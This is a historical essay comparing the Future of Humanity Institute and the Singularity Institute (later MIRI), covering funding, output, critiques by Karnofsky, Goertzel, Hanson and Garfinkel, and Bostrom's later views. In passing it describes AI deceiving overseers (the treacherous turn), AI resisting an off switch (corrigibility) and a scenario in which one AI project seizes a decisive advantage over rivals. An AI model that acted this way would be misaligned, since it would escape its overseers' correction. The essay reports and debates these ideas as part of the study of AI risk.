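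The figure for FHI's budget, £462,000 or about $711,000, is a *LessWrong* commenter's estimate. According to FHI's annual report, about half the budget came from Oxford's James Martin School and half from donors, who gave about £231,000 in the year to September 2009. The commenter doubled the donors' contribution. In his history, Sandberg puts the School's support at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or roughly £200,000 a year, which makes the estimate plausible.

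If the Singularity Institute's income arrived evenly through each year, it received about $580,000 in the same twelve months, so FHI had roughly a quarter more. But FHI's money bought less. A postdoctoral researcher there cost about $200,000 for two years, including benefits, office space and travel. Shulman estimated that one in every two or three hires would be as good as Sandberg or his colleague Toby Ord, so two years of such a person's work would cost $400,000 to $600,000.

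According to Karnofsky's notes from a February 2011 interview with the Singularity Institute's staff, Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year and Anna Salamon $36,000. Most visiting fellows received only room and board.

### Sotala's count

Kaj Sotala, a regular writer on *LessWrong*, compared what the two institutes had produced in *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* (Sotala 2011) because he wanted to know which would make better use of his donations. He took FHI's figures from its achievement report and most of the Singularity Institute's from its blog, since the Singularity Institute had no such report.

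| | FHI | Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 22 journal articles and 34 book chapters | 15 papers, including talks and working papers |
| Citations | 59, for the journal articles | 1 |
| Lectures and conference talks | 95 | Not counted |
| Media appearances | About 100 | Not counted, but far fewer |
| Policy advice | 23 groups or events | None listed |
| Visitors | A few distinguished academics | 27 visiting fellows |
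| Events | 3 academic meetings | Yearly Singularity Summits, a first Australian Summit and several others |
| Online | None listed | *LessWrong*, with over a million visitors by the end of 2010 |
| Income | About $711,000 in the year to September 2009 (commenter's estimate) | $426,000 in 2008 and $628,000 in 2009 |

Sotala thought FHI's achievements looked much more impressive overall and that it might be the better place for his money, but he noted that it was less focused on AI. Of the 59 citations to FHI's articles, 39 were to one on cognitive enhancement, a draft of which had been online since 2006. The other articles had 20 citations, and the brain emulation roadmap, which Sotala added separately, had 15. One commenter pointed out that a recent FHI researcher had written about John Locke's answer to a puzzle in the philosophy of perception. The citation count is good evidence that FHI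 was the more productive academic group, but weak evidence that it had done more about AI.

The two columns also cover slightly different periods, since FHI's report covered two years, while Sotala looked at three years of the Singularity Institute's work. This may be why he left out FHI's July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. FHI put videos of the conference online, along with highlights of the press coverage. The day after it ended, FHI helped host a workshop where academics and policymakers discussed what governments could do to prepare for catastrophes.

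### Who reached whom

FHI's media appearances included the BBC, *National Geographic*, *Time*, Finnish radio and an Iranian news agency. Its Oxford affiliation probably helped, since journalists could turn to a university for an expert on the distant future. FHI's staff also advised the British Home Office, the Singaporean prime minister's office and an American intelligence research agency.

The Singularity Institute reached people mainly through its own projects. Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, known as the Sequences, run to about a million words, and Sotala thought they might have more impact than all the papers from both institutes combined. Both institutes claimed *LessWrong*, but Sotala credited it to the Singularity Institute because Yudkowsky had largely created it.

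He did not count *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky began publishing online in 2010, in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist would. It had 18,911 reader reviews by late 2012. Some *Twilight* stories on the same website had more, as other readers soon found after a supporter claimed that it was the most reviewed story there.

The 2007 Summit cost about $102,000, but the institute began charging for entry in 2008, and by 2010 the Summit made a small profit. Hundreds of thousands of people watched recordings. Yudkowsky had earlier written that ideas one step beyond the familiar excite people, while ideas three steps beyond frighten them. The Summit's mixture of robotics, medicine and AI fit that view, whether or not he had it in mind.

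Nobody measured how many people the two institutes persuaded that AI was dangerous. A reader of Sotala's post remarked that citations are easier to count than converts. Media appearances are also a poor measure, since much of FHI's coverage was about other subjects, such as human enhancement. The Singularity Institute's audience was larger and more loyal, but a person could enjoy the Harry Potter novel or attend a Summit without accepting its claims about Friendly AI.

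### A division of labour

Luke Muehlhauser, who was not yet running the Singularity Institute, commented under Sotala's post that the two organisations complemented each other. He said FHI could give the subject credibility, peer-reviewed papers and academic books, while the Singularity Institute, being free of the university system, could do things that looked weird but attracted people. His examples were the Harry Potter novel and the institute's early work on Friendly AI, which he thought was far ahead of anything else in machine ethics in 2001.

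Muehlhauser repeated the argument as director in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser 2012), and quoted Bostrom making much the same point independently a few weeks after Muehlhauser's first comment. Bostrom thought that being part of a university made it easier for the Future of Humanity Institute to interest academics, recruit postdocs and be heard by policymakers and the media. The Singularity Institute could more easily hire people with unusual backgrounds and do grass-roots work like *LessWrong*. Bostrom said donors should probably support whichever of the two was about to close.

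Sotala lists the philosopher David Chalmers among FHI's visitors, and Muehlhauser lists him among the people whom the Singularity Summit had brought into the field. FHI also hired Daniel Dewey, whom Muehlhauser describes as a research associate of the Singularity Institute. By July 2012, FHI had been concentrating on AI for nine months, so it could now lend its credibility to the Singularity Institute's main concern.

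However, the argument was convenient for both directors, since it gave donors a reason not to choose between them. It also depends on the assumption that the less conventional partner does not damage the more respectable one. Muehlhauser conceded that the Singularity Institute had "some bad reputation" that a new organisation would not have. If that reputation made academics less willing to discuss AI risk, some of FHI's work went into undoing that effect, and neither director estimated how much.

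### Karnofsky's case against the organisation

GiveWell (2010) had already published a short verdict on the Singularity Institute in June 2010. GiveWell thought that the risks and benefits of AI were enormous and deserved serious discussion, and that it was a shame many people laughed at them, but it did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. Holden Karnofsky gave his full reasons in May 2012, in the long critique that also proposed tool AI.

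He judged the institute on evidence that an outsider could check. Its mission was unlike running a proven health programme, where past results predict future ones, so he had to rely on signs of general competence. *LessWrong* users reposted this part of his essay separately as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*. His main complaints were these:

- The institute had published an enormous amount but had not clearly answered basic objections.
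- Few impressive people endorsed its particular views. Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil supported it, but from what they had said in public, Karnofsky thought that both disagreed with it.
- It avoided tests of its own ability, such as building a useful product that others would recognise as an achievement.
- Its staff and supporters seemed to think themselves unusually rational, without good evidence.
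- It wanted to develop a theory of Friendly AI but spent most of its time on other things, including blog posts and rationality training.
- It had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080.

Karnofsky's most pointed complaint was about rationality, because that was what the Singularity Institute taught. Yudkowsky had warned his readers to be suspicious whenever they defined the rational person as someone other than the one who wins. Karnofsky agreed, and looked for evidence that the institute had succeeded. He had read most of Yudkowsky's Sequences and enjoyed them, but compared them to good essays about basketball, which do not show that their author can play.

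He thought that, because of overconfidence, the institute's staff tended to conclude that outsiders who rejected their arguments were less rational, instead of improving the arguments. He thought it also led them to favour people who already shared their assumptions when deciding whom to hire and whose criticism to take seriously.

Some of the institute's supporters also argued that its goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. Karnofsky rejected this as a "Pascal's Mugging", an argument that uses an enormous imagined payoff to outweigh any degree of doubt. The institute's staff had told him in 2011 that they rejected it too. But Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he met had relied mainly on this argument. The institute's outreach had apparently attracted supporters who defended it with reasoning its own staff thought was bad.

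Karnofsky (2012) advised people who wanted to reduce existential risk to put their money in a fund until a better organisation appeared. He thought this would serve the Singularity Institute's mission better than giving to the institute.

### The reply

Muehlhauser had read a draft and agreed with much of it, especially the criticism of the institute's past competence. In his full reply in July 2012, he conceded several points in detail. He quoted the writer Chris Hallquist, who had tried to summarise Yudkowsky's side of the debate with Hanson and found the points "not clearly articulated at all", and said he had felt the same way.

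He said that the institute had never tried very hard to get endorsements. He thought it more impressive that the leading AI textbook had several pages on AI risk and Friendly AI and discussed Yudkowsky's work. This is a fair point against judging the institute by citations alone, since the textbook reached students who would never see a conference paper on machine ethics.

He defended the years of outreach as a necessary first stage, because a team working on Friendly AI would need at least a few million dollars a year and exceptional mathematicians who cared about the problem. The institute had neither, and he thought that *LessWrong*, the Harry Potter novel and the Summit were the way to get both. That explains why the institute did outreach first, but its income was still well under a million dollars a year in 2009, nine years after its founding.

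Muehlhauser's answer on rationality was less convincing. He argued that rationality only weakly predicts success, because inherited money, intelligence and a capacity for hard work also matter. This weakens Karnofsky's test but does not offer a better one. Muehlhauser still thought the staff were more rational than most people, but he admitted that they had often overestimated themselves and that the institute's leaders had at times been "pretty irrational" about running an organisation.

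Two former employees had stolen the money. The institute had won judgments ordering them to repay it and had recovered several thousand dollars. At least three staff members now checked the accounts regularly.

In the comments under Karnofsky's post, Muehlhauser wrote that when he became director and phoned the institute's advisers, most of them told him that nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice before. For nearly every problem, he had read what experts recommended, talked to someone who had solved it, and done as they said. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation, and that the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded either. Another commenter, who had seen the same pattern at several charities, thought it normal for a small group of enthusiasts to take years to become a professionally run organisation.

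### The turn to mathematics

Some of the changes began before the critique. The institute's staff told Karnofsky in February 2011 that they were trying to publish in traditional journals, partly as a test of themselves. Salamon and Shulman were then working to get the institute's ideas into academic venues. Under Muehlhauser, the institute produced more formal papers and a strategic plan, and moved its rationality training to a separate organisation.

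MIRI made the larger change at the start of 2013, when it moved its main effort to technical research. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky explained why that October in a conversation with Karnofsky and two scientists with whom he often discussed MIRI, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. MIRI (2014) published the transcript.

Muehlhauser gave several reasons for MIRI's focus on technical work. He thought that nobody else would do it and that some strategic questions could be answered only by people who had tried to design a safe system. He also said that technical problems attracted cleverer people than strategy did, and that academics took such problems more seriously. Other groups, including FHI, had taken over the strategy, community building and rationality training that had occupied MIRI for most of its history.

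The division of labour between the two institutes partly reversed. In 2011 Muehlhauser had expected the Singularity Institute to attract the public while FHI wrote papers. By 2013 the Singularity Institute, now renamed MIRI, was holding mathematics workshops, and a result from a November 2012 workshop was being developed into a journal article. At FHI, Bostrom was finishing *Superintelligence*, which became a bestseller. His colleague Stuart Armstrong also wrote a short popular book, *Smarter Than Us*, which MIRI published in 2014.

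Yudkowsky thought that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI should work on it. He had never had much hope of approaching an AI project 30 years later and handing over results that would make its machine safe. He thought a project would need to have cared about safety from the beginning, far more than any did in 2013. He therefore wanted a community that did the research, rather than one that influenced others.

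Steinhardt saw a problem with MIRI leaving outreach to others, because it had chosen the approach to safety that needed outreach most. Doing more technical work on safety makes it possible to add safety to a system later in its design. Building safety in from the start may need less technical work, but it requires persuading the builders to start again in a different way, which takes much more outreach. Yudkowsky could answer that he expected either MIRI or some unusually careful project to build the machine, but that answer depends on such a project being ahead of everyone else.

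Steinhardt also doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the work. Muehlhauser had said earlier in the conversation that the quickest route to general AI was probably a huge, untidy combination of machine learning and specialised programs. That forecast has held up better than the policy of recruiting mathematicians, since the strongest AI systems of the following decade came from machine learning. Few of the people who built them would have come across MIRI's research on mathematical logic in their own work.

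### Bostrom on dangerous knowledge

MIRI turned away from the public because it thought its effort would do more good elsewhere. Bostrom had meanwhile written about a different reason for restraint, that true information can do harm. A circulated draft of *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2009) opened with a line from Ecclesiastes, "he that increaseth knowledge increaseth sorrow". The published version (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Bostrom thought people overlooked these risks because they are subtler than physical threats and because people generally presume that knowledge is good.

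The paper is mainly a classification. *Types of information hazards*, a summary on the EA Forum, gives his definitions of three types that bear on publicity:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly germ.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details.
- An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something dangerous, even if people could already have found it.

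The source code of a powerful AI would be a data hazard, while public warnings about AI are more likely to be attention hazards. A government told that the first superintelligence could give its owner control of the world might slow down, or it might try to build one before its rivals do. Hanson made a similar complaint in 2008, when he told Yudkowsky that announcing such plans would sound to others like a declaration of war.

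Although Bostrom had developed a theory of information hazards, he described the provocative idea of a decisive strategic advantage at length in *Superintelligence*. He therefore either did not think the idea was too dangerous to publish or thought the benefits of publishing it outweighed the danger.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, the philosopher Thomas Douglas and Sandberg described a related problem, which they called the unilateralist's curse, in a 2016 paper in *Social Epistemology*. If several people can each take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing an idea, the person who takes it will tend to be the one who most overestimates its value.

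Suppose that releasing a piece of information would do harm, and that each person who knows it has a 10% chance of mistakenly deciding that release would do good and releasing it. If five people decide independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, and with twenty people it is 88%, even if none of them is reckless.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommended a principle of conformity, under which each person gives some weight to what the others in the group would do. If the five agree to release the information only when at least three of them favour it, the chance of a mistaken release falls to just under 1%.

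The calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently. If all five have read the same books and talked to one another for years, they may all make the same mistake, and a vote will not catch it. The curse can also keep useful information secret. If any one of five people can block its release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, it stays hidden 41% of the time.

The unilateralist's curse bears on outreach because *LessWrong* let thousands of people write about AI risk under the Singularity Institute's name or in close association with it, as supporters did when they told Goertzel that his project would kill everyone. Only a handful of people spoke for FHI. But Bostrom and his colleagues presented the curse as a general principle about acting alone, so it would apply equally to an Oxford professor who decided by himself that the public needed to hear about superintelligence.

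### Why Oxford was careful

The Singularity Institute was at least as cautious about releasing technical knowledge as FHI was. When Karnofsky suggested in 2011 that the institute could show its ability through patents and commercially successful inventions, its staff answered that their mission was to get Friendly AI built before unfriendly AI, so publishing knowledge that could help anyone build general AI might work directly against them. Karnofsky replied that the institute could sell products in harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation, and he doubted that the risks outweighed the benefits. The staff broadly disagreed but said they were still discussing it.

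The Singularity Institute was applying the worry about dangerous knowledge that Bostrom analysed in his paper to its own research plans. This also made the institute harder to assess, because outsiders could not easily tell whether it was withholding results or had none. The Singularity Institute sounded less restrained than FHI, which suggests that fear of dangerous knowledge was not the main source of academic caution.

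FHI's place in a university also explains some of the difference. Sandberg recalls that in the early years staff felt strong pressure to write papers other academics would recognise as scholarship. Outside members of the philosophy faculty sat on appointment panels, so candidates also had to make sense to them. FHI found it nearly impossible to hire anyone without a conventional academic background. The Singularity Institute made Muehlhauser its director within three months of hiring him as a researcher, although he had no management experience.

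Oxford also encouraged some publicity. The James Martin School, FHI's main funder, wanted its institutes to answer the question "so what?" and paid for them to take their findings to policymakers around the world. Some FHI staff regarded speaking to the public as part of an academic's duty. Their worry about the media was mostly practical. According to Sandberg, too much exposure took time and attention and could set off "cascades of misunderstanding". British tabloids turned the staff's work into headlines about sleeping alien robots and Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Such headlines embarrass researchers, but they are not information hazards in Bostrom's sense, because the harm comes from false claims rather than true findings.

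FHI's later work suggests that the range of subjects in Sotala's count reflected the grants available at the time more than any reluctance to discuss AI. FHI's funding grew after *Superintelligence* was published. Open Philanthropy, which developed out of the GiveWell project that Karnofsky was working on in 2012, gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. With money it could spend as it liked, FHI expanded its work on AI, biological risks and the long-term future. Its researchers kept writing in a careful academic style, which suggests that by then they also preferred it.

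## Whether FHI toned down the Singularity Institute's ideas

Because FHI's researchers wrote cautiously, it is unclear whether their views were more moderate than the Singularity Institute's or the same views stated more quietly. Ben Goertzel argued in 2015 that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was largely Yudkowsky's thinking in academic form. Goertzel knew both men: he had been the Singularity Institute's director of research and had organised a conference with Bostrom in Oxford in 2012. The closest thing to a reply from FHI is the history Sandberg wrote when FHI closed.

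### Goertzel's comparison

Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, reviewed Bostrom's book alongside *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, a collection of Yudkowsky's blog posts. He put his conclusion in the heading "Scratch the surface of Bostrom, find Yudkowsky".

As far as Goertzel could tell, Yudkowsky had expressed every big idea in Bostrom's book before it came out, and Bostrom had added the detail and force of a good analytic philosopher. Goertzel compared Bostrom with David Chalmers, who in 2010 rigorously stated an argument about the singularity that Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil had made informally. Goertzel thought this kind of work was worth doing. Chalmers had shown, for example, that the vagueness of the word "intelligence" is no objection to the argument as long as technology can keep improving some of the abilities the word covers.

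Goertzel attributed six beliefs to both men and both institutes:

1. Superintelligence is very likely possible.
2. A machine that improves itself is a very likely route to it.
3. People will usually find it very hard to predict what such a machine will become.
4. A human-level AI that starts with human-friendly goals and can freely rewrite itself will probably lose them.
5. It will most likely end up with goals that have little in common with human values.
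6. The result would quite likely be the end of the human race.

Goertzel agreed with most of this list but not with the prediction of extinction. The item about an AI losing its goals does not match Bostrom's view well. Bostrom thought an AI would try to keep its goals, as Goertzel noted elsewhere in the article. Bostrom thought the danger lay in the goals its programmers gave it.

Goertzel thought Yudkowsky and Bostrom differed mainly in their wording. He found Yudkowsky blunt, while Bostrom qualified his claims so carefully that nobody could prove them wrong. Bostrom wrote that a "broad spectrum" of intelligent agents would probably pursue aims such as protecting themselves, and Goertzel asked whether that meant 90% of them or 0.01%. He found no sentence in which Bostrom said outright that ordinary engineering would probably produce an AI that killed everyone, but he sensed that opinion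 in much of the book. Chapter 8, for instance, is about whether doom is the default outcome, and no chapter is about whether utopia is.

This part of Goertzel's case is hard to test, because readers who know Yudkowsky's opinions will tend to read them into Bostrom's. But one of his examples is good. Bostrom wrote that in a fast takeoff the game would be lost before anybody noticed anything unusual. Nothing in his definition of a fast takeoff implies that it ends badly, so his wording claims more than his argument supports.

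Goertzel also found the same advice in Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work. Bostrom wrote that an international project to build safe superintelligence would need very tight control, and that its scientists might have to live in isolation, with a single monitored channel to the outside world. The United Nations could sponsor the project on behalf of all humanity, and it could still employ only one scientist. Goertzel wondered whether Bostrom had Yudkowsky in mind. The proposal reminded him of the Singularity Institute's early hope that a few brilliant people working in secret would build Friendly AI and save the world. Goertzel had a stake in this because his own OpenCog project published its code for anyone to use.

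Both plans assume that very few people are good enough to do the work, but they differ over who would be in charge. The Singularity Institute's early supporters did not plan to ask anyone's permission, whereas Bostrom's project would need the agreement of many governments. Goertzel understated this difference when he said that Bostrom seemed to have slightly more faith in government regulation than Yudkowsky did.

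He also hedged his main claim. He admitted that describing the book as Yudkowsky's creativity plus Bostrom's skill at analysis was an oversimplification and not quite fair to Bostrom, who had contributed many detailed ideas of his own.

### Hanson's unchanged objection

Robin Hanson had reached a similar view of the book a year earlier. In "I Still Don't Get Foom", a 2014 post on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that one of Bostrom's main premises had the same problem as Yudkowsky's views. He had looked at a few dozen reviews, and only two, both on Goodreads, mentioned it.

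Hanson objected to the idea of a local takeoff, in which one small project overtakes the world in weeks. He took "intelligence" to mean average ability across many mental tasks. Brains and computers both perform these tasks by combining many specialised modules. A system that was good at innovation in general would therefore need thousands of good modules, far more than he thought a project the size of the early nuclear or rocket programmes could produce. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen the choice between reasonable overall designs make a huge difference.

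Hanson asked readers to imagine someone in the year 1000 who knew only that "industry" was coming and that it involved iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it in the town square until everyone bowed down. But industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places, and Hanson expected that superintelligence would too.

He later added that Bostrom had given no argument for expecting such a takeoff and had assumed that readers would find it likely enough to be worth analysing. That is too harsh, since Bostrom did argue that AI might be easy to improve around human level. But Bostrom hardly addressed Hanson's question of why one project would improve so much faster than everybody else. Hanson had pressed Yudkowsky on this for weeks in 2008, on a blog that Bostrom's institute supported. If Bostrom had reached his conclusion independently,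 he would probably have had his own answer to its best-known critic, so this omission somewhat supports Goertzel's view.

### What each explanation predicts

If FHI took its views from the Singularity Institute and softened them, its researchers should have started from the same premises and given the same advice, with more qualifications. Critics should have been able to raise the same objections to both, as Hanson did. Ideas should mostly have moved from the Singularity Institute to FHI, and apparent disagreements should have disappeared once each side explained what it meant.

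If FHI's researchers thought independently of the Singularity Institute, they would probably have started from some different premises, asked different questions or recommended different things. Some ideas would probably have appeared at FHI first, and some disagreements would probably have lasted through years of argument between people who understood each other.

The two institutes may also have agreed because they shared a background. Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky all belonged to the Extropians in the 1990s, and both institutes drew on I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion and Steve Omohundro's work on the drives of AI systems. People who start from the same sources often agree without copying one another, so shared premises are weaker evidence that FHI toned down the Singularity Institute's ideas than they first appear. Different advice and lasting disagreements are better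 evidence of independence, because softening a view would not produce them.

### Who had the ideas first

The easiest part of Goertzel's case to check is where the ideas in *Superintelligence* came from. The table lists an earlier source for some of the main ideas, though others may have had them even earlier.

| Idea in *Superintelligence* | Earlier source |
|---|---|
| A machine that improves itself gets better at improving itself | Good (1965), Yudkowsky (1996) |
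| One decision-making body may come to rule the world | Bostrom (1998) |
| A harmless-sounding goal can lead to disaster | Bostrom (2002) |
| An AI should act on what humanity would want after careful reflection | Yudkowsky (2004) |
| The gap between a dull person and Einstein is tiny on the full scale of minds | Yudkowsky, in talks and posts |
| Very different goals give a machine reasons to protect itself and gather resources | Omohundro (2008), Shulman (2010) |
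| Cheap copies of digital workers push wages down | Hanson (1994) |
| Groups of self-sacrificing copies outcompete individuals | Shulman (2010) |

Bostrom clearly took some ideas from Yudkowsky. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's (2015) review of *Superintelligence*, notes that Bostrom followed Yudkowsky in describing the gap in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein as small. Bostrom also discussed coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that acts on humanity's considered wishes, and offered his own alternatives.

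But Yudkowsky also borrowed from Bostrom. He used the word "singleton" in his 2008 debate with Hanson and linked to Bostrom's note on it. Goertzel claimed only that Yudkowsky had expressed each idea before 2014, which may be true of nearly everything in the table. If Yudkowsky learned an idea from Bostrom, however, Bostrom was not toning down Yudkowsky's idea by including it in his book. Other ideas came from Hanson, who disagreed with Yudkowsky about takeoff, or from Omohundro, who belonged to neither institute.

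The paperclip machine shows how hard it can be to assign credit. Bostrom published the example in 2003, and Ough credits him with it. But FHI's 2012 paper on oracles, which Bostrom co-wrote, lists a *LessWrong* wiki page called "Paperclip maximiser" under Yudkowsky's name.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom also became worried at about the same time. Goertzel reprints the opening of "Staring into the Singularity", an essay Yudkowsky first wrote in 1996. It already contained the argument about ever-faster doublings that he used against Hanson in 2008. Yudkowsky calculated that the singularity would come in 2021 and wrote that he would like it sooner. Between 2000 and 2003, he came to see humane values as a separate problem, and Bostrom's paper warning about badly programmed superintelligence came out in 2002. They were corresponding during those years, and the dates are too close to show who influenced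 whom.

Sandberg says that *Superintelligence* grew out of Bostrom's work on existential risk, and that FHI's study group on general AI discussed the drafts and wrote research papers alongside them. He also says that FHI "formalized many discussions in the nascent AI safety community", giving the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses as examples, but that it was often not the only early group working on a topic. His account is compatible with much of what Goertzel wrote. The two differ mainly over how much credit someone deserves for making an informal idea precise.

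Making an idea more precise can also change it. Bostrom's formula for takeoff, for example, allowed for a slow takeoff, which Yudkowsky had treated as very unlikely in his informal version.

### Thanks and joint papers

The oracle paper thanked 13 people, including Yudkowsky, Shulman and Salamon from the Singularity Institute, as well as Hanson. Six of its 38 references are to work by Yudkowsky, and eight are to work by Bostrom. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also thanked all four in a much longer list, and he named Shulman and Muehlhauser among those who had sent especially detailed comments.

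Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also adopted the Singularity Institute's word "Friendliness" in the oracle paper, but a footnote broadens it to cover any constraint on an AI's behaviour or motives that stops it from harming people, deliberately or by accident. For Yudkowsky, a Friendly AI had goals that matched human values. An oracle with very limited, harmless goals could therefore be Friendly in the paper's sense but not in Yudkowsky's. This helps explain why Armstrong thought oracles were a worthwhile project in their own right and Yudkowsky did not.

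The joint papers are mixed evidence too. Sandberg lists "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", which Bostrom wrote with Yudkowsky, under FHI's work on the moral status of digital minds, a subject on which the institutes had no known disagreement. "Corrigibility", by Armstrong, Yudkowsky and two other MIRI researchers, drew on a 2010 FHI report in which Armstrong had proposed "utility indifference", which means adjusting an AI's goals so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing some event, such as someone pressing its off switch. The paper found problems with simple versions of this proposal.

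This contact doesn't show which explanation is right, because the field was so small that people would have met, read and thanked one another either way. Suppose that toning down and independence start out equally likely, and that the chance of finding Yudkowsky in FHI's acknowledgements is 95% if FHI borrowed its views and 90% if it only argued with him. Finding his name then raises the probability of borrowing from 50% to about 51%. Authors also thank people who disagree with them, as FHI's researchers did when they thanked both Yudkowsky and Hanson.

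### A critic inside FHI

FHI continued for another ten years after *Superintelligence* came out, and in that time one of its researchers, Ben Garfinkel, partly turned against the book. Garfinkel was a research fellow who worked on the governance of AI. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is an interview with him on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that had encouraged people to work on AI risk.

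Garfinkel treated Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays as a single set of "classic arguments". He thought people had written very little else about how an accident with AI could lead to existential catastrophe. He had found the arguments convincing at first, but now thought they relied too much on vague concepts, such as "optimisation power", and on simplified thought experiments.

Garfinkel also questioned whether general AI would arrive in one large jump. He suggested that systems might gradually take over more tasks and work more independently. By the time one system could do everything a person can, other systems might already have surpassed people at most things. Researchers would probably have seen smaller versions of any serious safety problem by then. He compared this with climate change, where years of warning have not solved the problem but have left people better off than if the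 climate had changed overnight.

Bostrom's idea of the treacherous turn partly answers this, because small failures would expose only the systems that were bad at hiding their faults. But the answer is weaker if many systems of different strengths are already in use, because people would then have seen some machines try to deceive them and fail.

Garfinkel's third objection was to the claim that human values are too complicated to program. Nobody can write down exact rules for recognising a face or flying a helicopter, yet machine learning systems had learned to do both. He asked why they could not also learn what people want. Bostrom or Yudkowsky could reply that they were worried about whether a superintelligence would act on human values, not whether it would understand them. A system that learns to predict what people want does not necessarily adopt it as a goal.

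Garfinkel's last objection was to how Bostrom and Yudkowsky made predictions. They had argued that most possible goals would lead a superintelligence to harm people. Garfinkel answered that most possible designs for an aeroplane have a window open. If a plane has 100 windows that can each be open or closed, only one of about 10^30 arrangements has them all closed. Engineers nevertheless build planes with closed windows because they choose the design. Predicting what AI will do therefore requires considering how people will build it and whether that process favours safe designs. Goertzel had made the same point when he said that an AI that humans engineer and teach is not a random mind.

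Garfinkel still thought AI safety work was among the best ways to improve the long-term future, partly because so few people were doing it. But he was uneasy that donors were spending millions of dollars and people were changing careers because of arguments with these gaps. Newer arguments seemed more plausible to him, though many of them had appeared only in a few recent blog posts.

In one respect, Garfinkel's criticism supports the view that FHI toned down the Singularity Institute's ideas, because it applies to both Bostrom and Yudkowsky. It also shows that FHI did not require its staff to defend its director's book. But Garfinkel joined after the book had made FHI well known, so his independence is weak evidence about Bostrom's in 2014.

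FHI's research had also moved away from MIRI's by then. Sandberg explains that FHI took up AI governance because solving the technical problem of safety might not be enough if companies and governments used AI badly. Its governance programme began in 2017, grew into FHI's largest team and left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent organisation. According to Ough, Jan Leike and Paul Christiano each spent a period at FHI before helping to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI on people's judgements of its answers. MIRI's researchers were proving theorems during this time. If FHI was independent of MIRI, we would expect the two to work on different questions, as they did, although some of the difference came from the people FHI could hire once it had more money.

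### Drexler, Yudkowsky and tools

The argument over tool AI also continued after 2015. In a later series of dialogues, Yudkowsky argued against specialised AI services of the kind Eric Drexler proposed at FHI. The blog Astral Codex Ten reviewed Yudkowsky's dialogue with Richard Ngo of OpenAI and traced Ngo's position partly to Drexler.

Ngo proposed a system that takes a situation and a goal and produces a plan, whether or not the situation is real. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and that such a system might be somewhat less dangerous. But he thought the danger lay in the ability to plan, and that this planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from an agent. Karnofsky had seen that same small step as a reason for hope, since a programmer could leave out the last instruction.

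Yudkowsky also thought the first people to build general AI would have three months to two years before others could do the same. In that time, they would have to use it to stop everyone else from building an AI that would destroy the world. His example was a machine that designed tiny robots to melt all the world's graphics processors, the chips that AI needs. He meant this to show how drastic the action would have to be, not to propose the best plan. This scenario resembles the decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's book, though in Bostrom's version governments backed the project.

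Drexler and Yudkowsky therefore still disagreed after years of argument, as one would expect if their views were independent. On this subject Bostrom was closer to Yudkowsky. Hanson did not change his mind either. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, he pointed out that academic citations show no field advancing mainly through a few large leaps, and that most innovation consists of many small improvements. He also thought the AI boom of the time looked like earlier ones. That judgement has aged badly, though his argument about small improvements has held up better.

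### Opposite advice

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both kept writing after FHI closed in April 2024. In 2019 Bostrom had still sounded much as he had in earlier years. His "vulnerable world hypothesis", as Sandberg summarises it, was that there may be a level of technology at which civilisations almost certainly suffer devastation unless they achieve the right kind of global coordination. Over the next few years, his advice and Yudkowsky's became almost opposite.

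In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue for the claim in the title and call on governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. In a paper on governance the same year, Bostrom proposed "open global investment", in which companies would develop general AI under government rules and people around the world could buy shares in them. This is very different from the closed international project he had described in 2014.

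In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) then asked when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people now alive mattered. He compared developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will die without better medicine. He replied to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Import AI, 2026).

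Suppose, as a simplification, that a person can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,000 years if it goes well, and will die at once if it goes badly. If the chance of disaster is p, building it gives an expected (1 − p) × 1,000 years, which is more than 40 if p is below 96%. If people value each extra year less than the one before, so that the value of a life rises with the square root of its length, the threshold falls only to 80%.

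The same approach can be used to estimate how long to wait. Suppose that 1% of people die each year and that the present risk is 20%. A year's delay reduces the expected benefit to people alive today by about 1%, so the delay is worthwhile only if safety research in that year lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Researchers might make progress that fast once they have a nearly finished system to study, but probably not many years earlier. This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's motto "swift to harbor, slow to berth", quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best course was to reach general AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warned that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

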